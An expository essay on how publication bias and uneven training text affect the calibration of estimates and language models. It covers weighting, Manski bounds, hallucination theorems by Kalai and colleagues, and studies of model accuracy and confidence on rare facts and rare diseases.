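Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. Their studies have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They get significant results for 160 of the true hypotheses and 40 of the false ones, so there are 200 significant results and 800 null ones. Journals publish every significant result and one in 20 null results. A reader sees 240 papers, of which 200 (83%) report significant results, although only 20% of the tests gave significant results.

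By Meng's formula, ρ is 0.89 here, far larger than in any election poll. The literature's estimate of how often tests succeed is off by 63 percentage points. An estimate from a single result drawn at random from the 1,000 would typically be off by 40 points, so it would usually be more accurate than an estimate from the whole literature.

A reader who knows the selection ratio can easily correct for this by counting each published null result 20 times. That gives 200 significant results and 40 × 20 = 800 null ones, so the success rate is 20% again. In general, weighting counts each case in inverse proportion to its chance of getting into the sample.

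A reader who doesn't know the ratio can get almost any answer from the same 240 papers:

| Assumed selection ratio | Estimated share of tests that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 83% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 (correct) | 20% |
| 30 | 14% |

Measured ratios for real literatures run from about 3 to more than 30, which covers most of this table. More papers wouldn't help, because if 24,000 were selected in the same way, 83% would still be positive and every row would stay the same.

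Correct weighting recovers the share of tests that succeed, which need not equal the share of hypotheses that are true. Both happen to be 20% in this example. Under Briggs and colleagues' assumptions for political science, 75% of hypotheses are true, but tests still succeed only 20% of the time because the studies have low power. To work out the share of true hypotheses from the success rate, a reader also has to know the power of the studies.

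The filter distorts the ranking of hypotheses less than their probabilities. If the selection ratio is 20 in every field, the filter multiplies the odds of every kind of hypothesis by 20. A model that learned these odds would still rank the hypotheses correctly, and dividing the odds by 20 would correct its probabilities. If the ratio varies between fields, the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose tests succeed 30% of the time in a field with a selection ratio of 3 and 20% of the time in a field with a ratio of 30. The published success rates are then 56% and 88%, so the field with the lower true success rate appears to have the much higher one.

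### When no weight works

If journals publish no null results at all, weighting cannot correct the sample, because a reader who sees 200 positive papers has no null papers to weight. Weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of entering the sample. The correct weight for each kind of case is its frequency in the population divided by its frequency in the sample, and without overlap this means dividing by zero for some cases. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) states the condition formally as absolute continuity, which requires that any set of cases with zero probability in the training population also have zero probability in the target population.

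Weighting is unreliable even when overlap is thin rather than absent. If journals published one null result in 400, a reader would expect to see two of the 800 and would count each one 400 times. If one or four happened to be published instead, the estimated success rate would be 33% or 11%. Meng points out that such estimates are also extremely sensitive to errors in the weights, because a small error in a rare case's estimated chance of selection changes its weight enormously.

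Whether a statistician can work out the weights from the data depends on why cases are missing. The usual classification comes from a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Results are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the data, as when a flood destroys one archive out of many. They are, confusingly, called missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the statistician can see. For example, small universities might publish fewer of their studies, but if a register lists every study and where it took place, weighting by university would correct the sample. Results are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for everything the statistician can see. Publication bias is an example, since a null result is missing largely because it is null. A statistician can't estimate the selection ratio from the published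 papers without further assumptions, and so needs another source, such as a register of trials or a set of replications.

The economist Charles Manski asked what a researcher can conclude without assuming anything about the missing cases. If a share f of the cases is visible and a share p of those is positive, the overall share of positives lies between f × p, when every missing case is negative, and f × p + (1 − f), when every missing case is positive. For the 1,000 hypotheses, a reader who knows how many tests took place can say that between 20% and 96% succeeded. This range is very wide, but it must contain the true share if the papers report their results correctly.

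Assumptions narrow the range, and the reader can see how much each one narrows it. The upper limit falls from 96% to 83% if null results are assumed to be no easier to publish than significant ones, and to 63% if they are assumed to be at least three times as hard to publish. The width of Manski's original range is always 1 − f, the share of cases that are missing. For a kind of hypothesis that nobody has tested, f is zero and the range runs from 0 to 100%.

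These bounds can miss the true value when some reports are false. Of the 74 older antidepressant trials, 48 appeared positive in the journals and 23 were missing, so Manski's formula puts the share of positive trials between 65% and 96%. The FDA's figure of 51% is below that range because 11 of the 48 were trials the FDA had not judged positive.

### Weights in a neural network

Machine learning developers usually apply weights through importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's contribution to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A developer could, for instance, count each published null result 20 times. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this works by training networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. The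 weights changed how many images the network classified as dogs early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to recognise paraphrases.

A small model has to make some mistakes on its training data, and the weights determine which ones. The effect of the weights fades in a large network because it can classify every training example correctly, which leaves no mistakes to trade off.

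The network can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Let z be an example's margin, a measure of how confidently the network classifies it correctly. The standard cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z) when z is large. Giving the example a weight w makes this w × e^(−z), which equals e^(−(z − ln w)). So a weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting about 5.5 from the margin. As training continues, the margins grow without limit, so this fixed shift matters less and less.

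Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, therefore tried losses that fall more slowly, such as 1/z. A weight of 256 makes this 256/z, which has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin becomes. They proved that the weights then still affect the final result for linear classifiers. When one class is much rarer in training than in testing, they showed that a classifier trained in the standard way errs at least an eighth of the time. The new loss can bring the error close to zero, but it needs the cube of the usual weights. In their experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

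Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values, also restores some of the effect, as does stopping training early. But the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty or the stopping time, and there is no obvious way to choose either to match a given selection ratio.

Pretraining a language model is probably different. The same words continue in different ways in different documents, so a model that doesn't memorise its text can't bring the loss near zero. It has to trade off fitting some continuations against fitting others, and the weights on training examples should continue to affect that trade-off. Their effect is more likely to fade in later training, when a developer may run a model many times over a small set of labelled answers. These experiments also measured which class a network chose, not its probabilities, which could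 be far too extreme even when it chose well.

Flexible models may not need weights if the only problem is uneven coverage. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied covariate shift, where the training data and the target population contain different mixes of questions, but each question has the same distribution of answers in both. If the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship between questions and answers, it converges to that relationship without weights as the data grow. Weights matter when no version of the model can fit the truth everywhere, because they determine where it fits best. A corpus with far more about the United States than about India is roughly a case of covariate shift, as long as it contains enough about India.

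Publication bias is harder to deal with because a study's result affects whether it gets published. A more flexible model with more data will only learn the published success rate more exactly, and that rate differs from the true one.

### Calibration for many populations at once

Weights are specific to one target population, but people ask a language model questions that its developer can't foresee. A possible substitute is multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to be calibrated both on average and within each of many overlapping groups.

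Suppose a model forecasts whether clinical trials will succeed. In its training data, 90% of trials are short and succeed 60% of the time, and 10% are long and succeed 20% of the time. A model that forecasts a 56% chance of success for every trial is calibrated on these data. If a hospital uses it on trials that are half short and half long, the true success rate is 40%, but the model still forecasts 56%. A model that is calibrated within each group forecasts 60% for short trials and 20% for long ones. Its average forecast for the hospital's trials is 40%, which is correct, and its average would be correct for any other mixture too.

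In 2022 Michael Kim and colleagues showed that this works for much more complicated differences between populations. Let y be the outcome, p the forecast and w the weight that would convert the training population into a target population. The true success rate in the target is the average of w × y over the training population, and the model's estimate is the average of w × p. The two agree if w × (y − p) averages to zero. Multicalibration keeps this average close to zero for every weight in a whole family, so a single model can do nearly as well on each target as an analyst who had worked out the weights for that target alone.

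The guarantee requires overlap between the training data and the cases the model will be used on. If the training data contain no long trials, reweighting the short ones cannot make up for their absence. The guarantee also requires unfiltered outcomes. A developer who checked calibration in a thousand subject areas using only published results would get a model that predicted published results well in all of them, but not necessarily unpublished ones.

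### Where text differs from a survey

A survey records one answer per respondent, but a text corpus does not contain one string per fact. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution built to approximate the distribution of strings in a language, and its quality as how close that approximation is. A string can be a false statement or the thousandth repetition of a true one. A famous experiment may appear in textbooks, news stories and blog posts, while an obscure replication of it appears once. Repetition is therefore a further filter on top of publication. Nobody has a list of all claims from which to calculate f or ρ, so Meng's effective sample sizes do not carry over to text, although his warning about size still applies.

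Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, reports an anonymous reviewer's objection that training sets are now so large that they are the entire "data universe" and no longer a sample. In Meng's terms, f would then be 1 and the error would be zero. Rogers replies that training data leave out most speech and much of what people write on closed platforms, and that access to technology is unequal. Even a complete collection of human writing would have f = 1 only for questions about what people have written. It would still lack the studies that nobody wrote up, so f would be below 1 for the question of how often experiments succeed.

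Text also contains information about how it was selected, which survey responses usually lack. Newspapers report plane crashes and ignore safe landings, so someone who counted the flights in the news would conclude that flying is very dangerous, but newspapers also print accident rates. Similarly, a model can learn about selection from trial registers, replication projects and papers about publication bias, including those that estimate the selection ratio. The rule that a sample can't reveal its own defects is therefore weaker for text. A model trained on this research could discount a literature in which 83% of results are positive. For a field where the ratio hasn't been measured, though, its forecast would have to reflect the whole range in the table above, where ratios between 3 and 30 give success rates between 63% and 14%.

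A model may have this information and still not use it. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tests whether language models notice statistical traps in data, including Berkson's paradox, where selecting cases on two unrelated traits makes the traits look related. For example, if a journal accepts papers that are either surprising or very careful, its surprising papers will tend to be less careful, even if the submissions show no such pattern. According to the paper, language models are particularly prone to this mistake because they rely on the summaries and correlations they are given without examining how the cases were selected. A model that avoided the trap in a dataset it was given might still fail to correct for the selection in its own training text, which it can't inspect in the same way.

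Reasoning can also take a model beyond the cases in its training text. An engineer can calculate the load that a new bridge will carry even if nobody has built one like it. Instead of overlap, the calculation relies on the assumption that the laws of mechanics hold for the new bridge as they did for the old ones. That assumption is very safe for bridges, but a similar assumption is much less safe for a drug with a new mechanism, where most candidates that look promising in theory may fail for reasons nobody anticipated. Any probability that a model gets by counting or weighting past cases still requires overlap, while a probability that it gets by reasoning depends on the quality of the theory.

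Mathematical guarantees for language models depend on the same conditions. Haobo Yang (2026) proves in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* that a well-calibrated model can replace human subjects in estimating average responses. The proof assumes that the training data are representative enough and excludes kinds of experiment that have no analogue in them. Both conditions are doubtful for research at the edge of human knowledge.

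A small random sample of outcomes can give a reliable estimate of the success rate when a large selected sample can't. If a laboratory drew 100 hypotheses at random from the 1,000 and published every result, it would estimate the 20% success rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests when combining them with large ones. Ordinary next-word training doesn't weight sources this way, so a report of those 100 tests would count for little more than any other document of the same length. A developer who wanted the model's probabilities to reflect the test results would have to use them separately, for example to correct the model's forecasts after training.

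## What has been proved about calibration beyond the training text

A model trained on an error-free random sample of what people write would still lack every fact that the sample missed. The total probability of those facts, which statisticians call the missing mass, is the share of new text that would state something the model has never seen. Several theorems about language models start from this quantity.

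### Estimating what a sample missed

The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of the missing mass in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a sample has a million documents, each stating one person's birthday, and 200,000 of them are the only document about that person. A document picked at random from the sample has a 20% chance of stating a fact that appears in no other document. A new document from the same source should state a fact missing from the sample about as often, so the missing mass is about 20%.

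The estimate works for any mixture of common and rare facts, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of documents. With a million documents, there is a 99% probability that the estimate is within about 0.7 percentage points of the true missing mass.

A sample usually can't reveal its own defects. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem by assuming random sampling, but it only measures what is missing relative to the source of the text. If a laboratory never writes up a null result, no amount of new text will contain it, so the estimate doesn't count it as missing.

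### Why a calibrated base model produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove that a base model with a certain kind of calibration must produce plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). Their definition of calibration compares how often a model generates a claim with how often people write it. For example, across all the claims that a calibrated model generates with a probability of one in a million each, the average frequency of a claim in natural text is also one in a million. Users usually care instead about how a model's confidence compares with how often it is right.

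The theorem describes an idealised world. Training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, each contains at most one claim, and all the claims are true. There are far more false claims of the same kind than true ones. Nothing in the text helps to tell which unseen claims are true, so all of them are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in new text. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Their example is a post about what somebody ate for lunch, where, when and why. Under these assumptions, with at least 99% probability,

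falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are small if the training text is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. If the missing mass is 20%, claims from the training text make up only 80% of new text. A model that only repeated its training text would never state a falsehood, but it would be miscalibrated because it would give those claims 100% of its probability. About 20% of a calibrated model's output has to be unseen claims. Nearly all of those are false, and the model can't pick out the true ones, so it is wrong nearly 20% of the time.

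A much stronger bound is impossible. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude model that states a random fact from the training text 80% of the time and a random unseen claim 20% of the time. It is almost perfectly calibrated in their sense and is wrong at most 20% of the time.

The theorem applies only to some kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of its lunches. But most academic papers appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so the theorem doesn't explain why models have invented so many references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. The theorem also doesn't apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right without having seen them. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge too that real documents each contain many facts,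 which might lower the minimum error rate.

### From generating answers to checking them

The theorem works poorly for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is then 300/364, or 82%, which is larger than the 20% it is subtracted from, so the bound guarantees nothing at the 99% level. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a different proof that handles birthdays and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers.

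They start from an easier task than generating an answer, which is to judge whether a given answer is valid. Half of the test examples are valid answers from the training source and the other half are random errors. Any base model can do this task: it accepts an answer if its probability of generating it is above a threshold, which they set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

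generation error rate ≥ 2 × checking error rate − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ,

where δ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the answers above the threshold and the share of real text they make up.

The proof covers the two mistakes the checker can make. If it accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above the threshold. If it rejects valid answers that make up much of the real text, a model with a small δ must also give much of its probability to answers below the threshold. There are too few valid answers to account for that total at such low probabilities, so most of it goes to errors.

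Suppose 20% of the birthday questions concern people who are not in the training text. The checker can only guess on those, so it gets half of them wrong, or 10% of all the questions. Doubling this gives a generation error rate of about 20%. The full theorem also corrects for sample size. If 20% of a million training examples are birthdays stated only once, its lower bound on the error rate is only about 8%. With a hundred million examples, any model with δ = 0 errs at least 18% of the time, and at least one such model errs at most 20.1% of the time.

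This proof requires less calibration than the earlier one, because δ concerns a single threshold. It also includes a reason to expect δ to be small in a base model. If the answers above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the training loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should learn it.

Other causes of error fit the same scheme. Some questions have a definite answer that is too hard to compute. For example, a checker without the key can't do much better than guess what an encrypted message says. Open problems in mathematics may resemble this case more than the birthdays, because the answer follows from known axioms but finding it may take more computation than the model has. The model may also be poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK",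 it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and found one.

### Models that can say "I don't know"

A model that answered questions using a database of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors and could still be useful. Errors are therefore inevitable only for base models, which are trained to imitate text. They say "I don't know" about as often as people write it in similar places. A model that abstains more often departs from the distribution of text, which makes it miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense.

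A model that states false facts could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, it gives each date a probability of about 0.3%, and each is right about 0.3% of the time. The model is then calibrated, but nearly every date it states is false. The theorems therefore don't rule out accurate probabilities for facts the model has never seen. However, a user who sees only one of the dates can't tell that the model was guessing.

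Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" would score zero. A model with a chance q of being right would then expect to score

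q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and at 90% it is nine. Varying the threshold would test whether the model's confidence has the right size as well as the right order.

The incentive to guess under right-or-wrong marking follows from arithmetic. It is less clear how much this incentive contributes to the false statements real models make, since the paper doesn't train any models under the proposed scoring. That scoring also needs an answer key, so it can't directly teach a model when to abstain on questions that nobody has answered.

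### Trading calibration for fewer falsehoods

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on bigram models, which choose each word using only the word before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the falsehood rate could be lower than the share of facts seen once without violating the bound.

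They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some of the training examples. In one experiment they fine-tuned T5-small, an early Google language model, on invented biographies in which 28% of the facts appeared once. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and the rate of false statements fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition.

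The effect was less dependable in two GPT-2 models, early OpenAI models that are closer in design to today's chatbots. Repetition late in training increased their rate of falsehoods, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to produce fewer falsehoods but doesn't guarantee that it will. Repetition probably works by making the model produce well-learned claims more often, which gives it no new information about unseen ones.

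Could a model give up calibration and still say new things without stating falsehoods? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in Kalai and Vempala's world it almost certainly could not. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training text. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and U the number of unseen statements. With a probability of at least 1 − δ (here δ is the chance that the bound fails),

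falsehood rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

If there are at most a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. A model that spreads its guesses over many unseen statements will mostly produce false ones, because they far outnumber the true ones, and a model that concentrates on a single unseen statement has no basis for choosing a true one.

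Das and Srivastava also drop the assumption that unseen claims have the same expected frequency in text. Without it, Kalai and Vempala's bound had an error term that grew with the number of training documents, which left open the possibility that enough text would solve the problem. The new bound has no such term. But to express their result in terms of missing mass, Das and Srivastava have to divide by K + 1, so with a million facts, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only that the falsehood rate is at least 0.00002%. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a far better estimate of the rate where its extra assumption holds.

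### Unseen claims that are likely to be true

Scientists consider some untested claims more likely than others. A chemist can name compounds that probably exist and others that almost certainly don't. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model has almost no chance of discovering anything. They add a frontier of plausible claims, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training text. All other unseen claims remain arbitrary.

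A model's ratio of discoveries to falsehoods depends on what share of its frontier claims are true. If 10% are true, it makes one discovery per nine falsehoods on average. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the overall rate of discovery lies between two limits that both rise with the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. When there are many such facts, the text doesn't cover everything in its source, which leaves more truths to find and more room for error.

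They tested this by fine-tuning two openly available models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on November 2024 records from the Materials Project, a database of chemical compounds. The models then had to give the exact formulas of materials added to the database between then and September 2025. As the researchers raised the share of rare training examples from 0 to 100%, both models recovered more of the new formulas. A second task, predicting changes to DNA sequences, showed the same pattern. In another test, on held-out materials from the 2024 database, the models produced more discoveries but also more falsehoods.

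These experiments test the theorem only loosely. In the materials task, a "fact seen once" was a combination of chemical elements that appeared in only one training record, and a valid material that wasn't the recorded target counted as a failure. Still, the result held when the number of different combinations was fixed, so it wasn't due to variety alone. Training on the same data three or five times made the result disappear and worsened calibration when a high share of the examples were rare.

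The theory gives no way to calculate how often a model's frontier claims are true, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. A laboratory needs this frequency to decide whether to test a proposal. It plays the same role as the base rate, and counting facts in the training text does not provide it.

### Why next-word training can calibrate answers

Kalai and colleagues' argument about training loss concerns a single threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to explain their finding that agreement among a base model's sampled answers is usually well calibrated.

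Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to its top answer on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability from every wording of the top answer to the alternatives. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible and has some theoretical support, but nobody has proved it for real language models.

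The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely, it has to estimate before the first word how likely it is to end up answering "Paris" in any wording. It can do this without determining whether "Paris" is correct.

The explanation also accounts for why step-by-step reasoning harmed calibration in mathematics, since a model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. On school problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next. Post-training that maximises a reward can also break calibration, because the link between calibration and loss holds only for losses that are proper scoring rules.

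Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, models were better calibrated when the add-on could predict their answers well. A developer could run this check on questions that nobody has answered, because it doesn't require correct answers. Passing it would not be enough to show that a model is calibrated on them, because the explanation also requires the questions and their answers to follow the same distribution as the training text.

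### Calibrated to text or to truth

All these results compare a model with the distribution of text. Das and Srivastava state that in the framework they share with Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that can occur in the source. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a statement counts as true if it appears there and as a hallucination otherwise. In one of Das and Srivastava's experiments, with models trained on customer reviews, a generated text counted as valid if a judge thought it could be a review.

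The training loss has the same limitation. Suppose a share r of the relevant papers report a success, and a model gives success a probability of q. Its average loss is

−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = r. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, training on the published papers would therefore push the model towards 83%, although only 20% of all the tests succeeded. The model would still look perfectly calibrated on papers withheld from training.

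Kalai and Vempala draw conclusions about truth from the training text by assuming that the text has no errors. This assumption is not enough if the text omits failures, as in the example, where every paper could be accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the answers that people often write are wrong.

A model calibrated to its training text is calibrated to the truth only if claims are true as often as the text suggests. This roughly holds for capital cities, since most texts name the right one. For an untested drug, the text may contain a company's hopes and published results for similar drugs, but it contains no result for the drug itself, so the training loss can't correct a wrong forecast.

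A model could still use what it has read about publication bias to correct its forecasts, but next-word training rewards that correction only where the training text contains it.

### When the questions change

A developer who uses well-documented questions to learn how far to trust a model on others faces a problem that machine-learning researchers call domain adaptation. The learner has questions and answers from one domain but only questions from another. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper bound on the learner's error in the new domain. The bound is the sum of the error in the old domain, a measure of how different the two sets of questions look, and the lowest combined error that any single rule could achieve in both domains. The learner can estimate the first two terms but not the third, which depends on answers it doesn't have.

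In another paper that year, Ben-David and different colleagues proved that the learner needs this missing information. Unless the two sets of questions look similar and a single rule works well in both domains, no algorithm can be sure of succeeding without answers from the new domain. This is true even if any question that occurs in both domains has the same answer in each.

These theorems concern classification errors, but the same problem applies to probabilities. Suppose a model's training data includes trial results only for conventional drugs, and the model is asked to forecast the success rate of a new type. The data may be equally compatible with a rate of 20% and one of 80%. The model will make the same forecast in either case, so it will be off by at least 30 percentage points in one of them. Only trial results for the new type, or a biological theory that rules out one of the two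 rates, can show which rate is correct.

### What feedback makes possible

Even a forecaster who learns every outcome can't guarantee calibration with a fixed rule. Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasters who update their beliefs consistently and see each outcome before making the next forecast must expect to be calibrated in the long run. This expectation depends on their own beliefs about the world, and David Oakes proved in 1985 that no such set of beliefs ensures calibration on every possible sequence of events.

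Suppose it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. It then rains after 100% of the low forecasts and 0% of the others, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Improving the forecasting rule doesn't help, because the weather depends on the forecast.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing partly at random. Each day's outcome may depend on all past forecasts and on the forecaster's method, but not on that day's random draw. One such method allows only round numbers, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and keeps a record of what happened after each. Because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and one of 100% can never be too low, the allowed numbers must include either one with a perfect record or two neighbours, the lower of which has been too low and the upper too high. The forecaster uses the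 perfect number if there is one. Otherwise, the forecaster chooses randomly between the neighbours, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. Whatever happens next, the errors tend to cancel, except for a remainder that depends on the spacing of the numbers.

The rule requires a record of outcomes, so it cannot help a language model that answers questions about untested hypotheses from memory. Feedback could also reduce the falsehoods in Kalai and Vempala's setting. Das and Srivastava interpret hallucination as a consequence of saying new things without feedback about meaning, and suggest that evaluating a model's output and retraining it may reduce falsehoods while the model continues to say new things.

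The value of the feedback depends on which outcomes the forecaster sees. If a company drops every drug its model rates below 30%, it will never learn whether those forecasts were too low. The randomising rule has a similar weakness, because a forecaster who uses it but sees only published results will become calibrated only to those results.

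## Tests on facts, diseases and languages that text covers thinly

The missing mass includes only facts that the training text lacks, but a model can also fail to learn facts that the text contains. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. To check that the documents made the difference, the team retrained a smaller model without some of them, and its accuracy fell on the questions those documents covered.

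Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review later work in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and give several reasons why models lose rare facts. Each mention of a fact slightly changes the network's parameters, and updates from more common text can overwrite the few changes that a rare fact produces. A model can also reduce its training loss by learning a generic answer instead of the specific one, for example that somebody born in 18th-century France was a peasant. Its wrong answers about obscure people will then tend to be plausible.

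A model that is less accurate on rare facts can still be calibrated, as long as its confidence falls by the same amount. If its confidence falls by less, it is overconfident on the subjects where users will find its answers hardest to check.

### Common and rare facts

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions. It compared the third of questions whose answers have the most-viewed Wikipedia pages with the third whose answers have the least-viewed. The models stated their confidence in each answer. A model that said "I don't know" then had to give its best guess, so every question had an answer to score.

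GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 60% on common facts to 30% on rare ones, and its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.20. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 54% to 21%, and its ECE rose from 0.26 to 0.48. If all of this error was overconfidence, average confidence fell much less than accuracy did, from 67% to 50% for GPT-5 mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-4o mini.

GPT-4o mini's discrimination held up better than its calibration. In one version of the test, the prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and advised the model to be truthful and humble. On rare facts, GPT-4o mini then declined 72% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 85% of those it would have got right. On common facts, the figures were 58% and 81%. But it still answered far too often. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the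 chance of being right is above 70%. Of the rare-fact answers that GPT-4o mini gave, 43% were right, compared with 47% for GPT-5 mini.

Page views are an imperfect measure of coverage because they reflect what people read now, not what was in the training text. Part of the accuracy gap may also come from guessing, since a model that has no information about a question and guesses a famous name will be right more often when the answer is famous.

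### Rare diseases and obscure products

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the clinical findings of 2,000 real patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for five ranked diagnoses with a confidence for each. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than ten people in a million. One of the eight small open models they tested did badly on both ultra-rare and less rare diseases. The other seven put the right disease first for 33% to 41% of patients with less rare diseases, but for less than 5% of patients with ultra-rare ones.

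The largest of the eight, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B, has 32 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 41% on the less rare diseases to 4% on the ultra-rare ones, and its ECE rose from 0.42 to 0.73. Those figures imply that its average confidence fell only from roughly 83% to 77%, so a doctor reading its confidence scores would have had almost no warning of the drop in accuracy. Yet its stated confidence ranked its answers on ultra-rare diseases very well, with an AUROC of 0.905. The smallest models' stated confidence was close to useless for ranking answers, with AUROCs of 0.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.51 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

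By contrast, the AUROC of token probabilities for the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 0.79 on the less rare diseases to 0.36 on the ultra-rare ones, where wrong diagnoses tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. This is probably because the name of a well-known disease is easier to predict word by word than the unusual name of the correct one.

Good ranking also helps little when almost all the diagnoses are wrong. With an accuracy of 4.3%, the model correctly diagnoses 43 of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases. If a hospital acts only on the 100 most confident diagnoses, at most 43 of them can be correct, even with an AUROC of 1. Recalibration can't raise that limit because it doesn't change the diagnoses.

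DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, did much better. It correctly diagnosed 48% of patients with less rare diseases and 19% of those with ultra-rare ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised the ultra-rare figure to 22%, although the model returned no usable answer for some of the harder cases. For the two versions of this model and a smaller related model, the most confident tenth of ultra-rare diagnoses was right 69% to 79% of the time. These figures are inflated, because many answers had the same stated confidence and Jiang and colleagues broke the ties in the models' favour. With ties broken at random, only one of the three reached 50%.

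It is less clear that thin coverage caused the fall, because journals may write often about a disease that few patients have. Jiang and colleagues used the number of patient records for each disease in their database as a stand-in for published coverage, and found that 95% of the accuracy gap remained when they compared diseases with equal numbers of records. This check is rough, and they mention another study which found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, but was linked to how often medical papers mentioned them. A few famous diseases also inflate the gap. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone makes up 35% of the less rare cases in the database. If every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy falls by a factor of two to six, not nine to 25.

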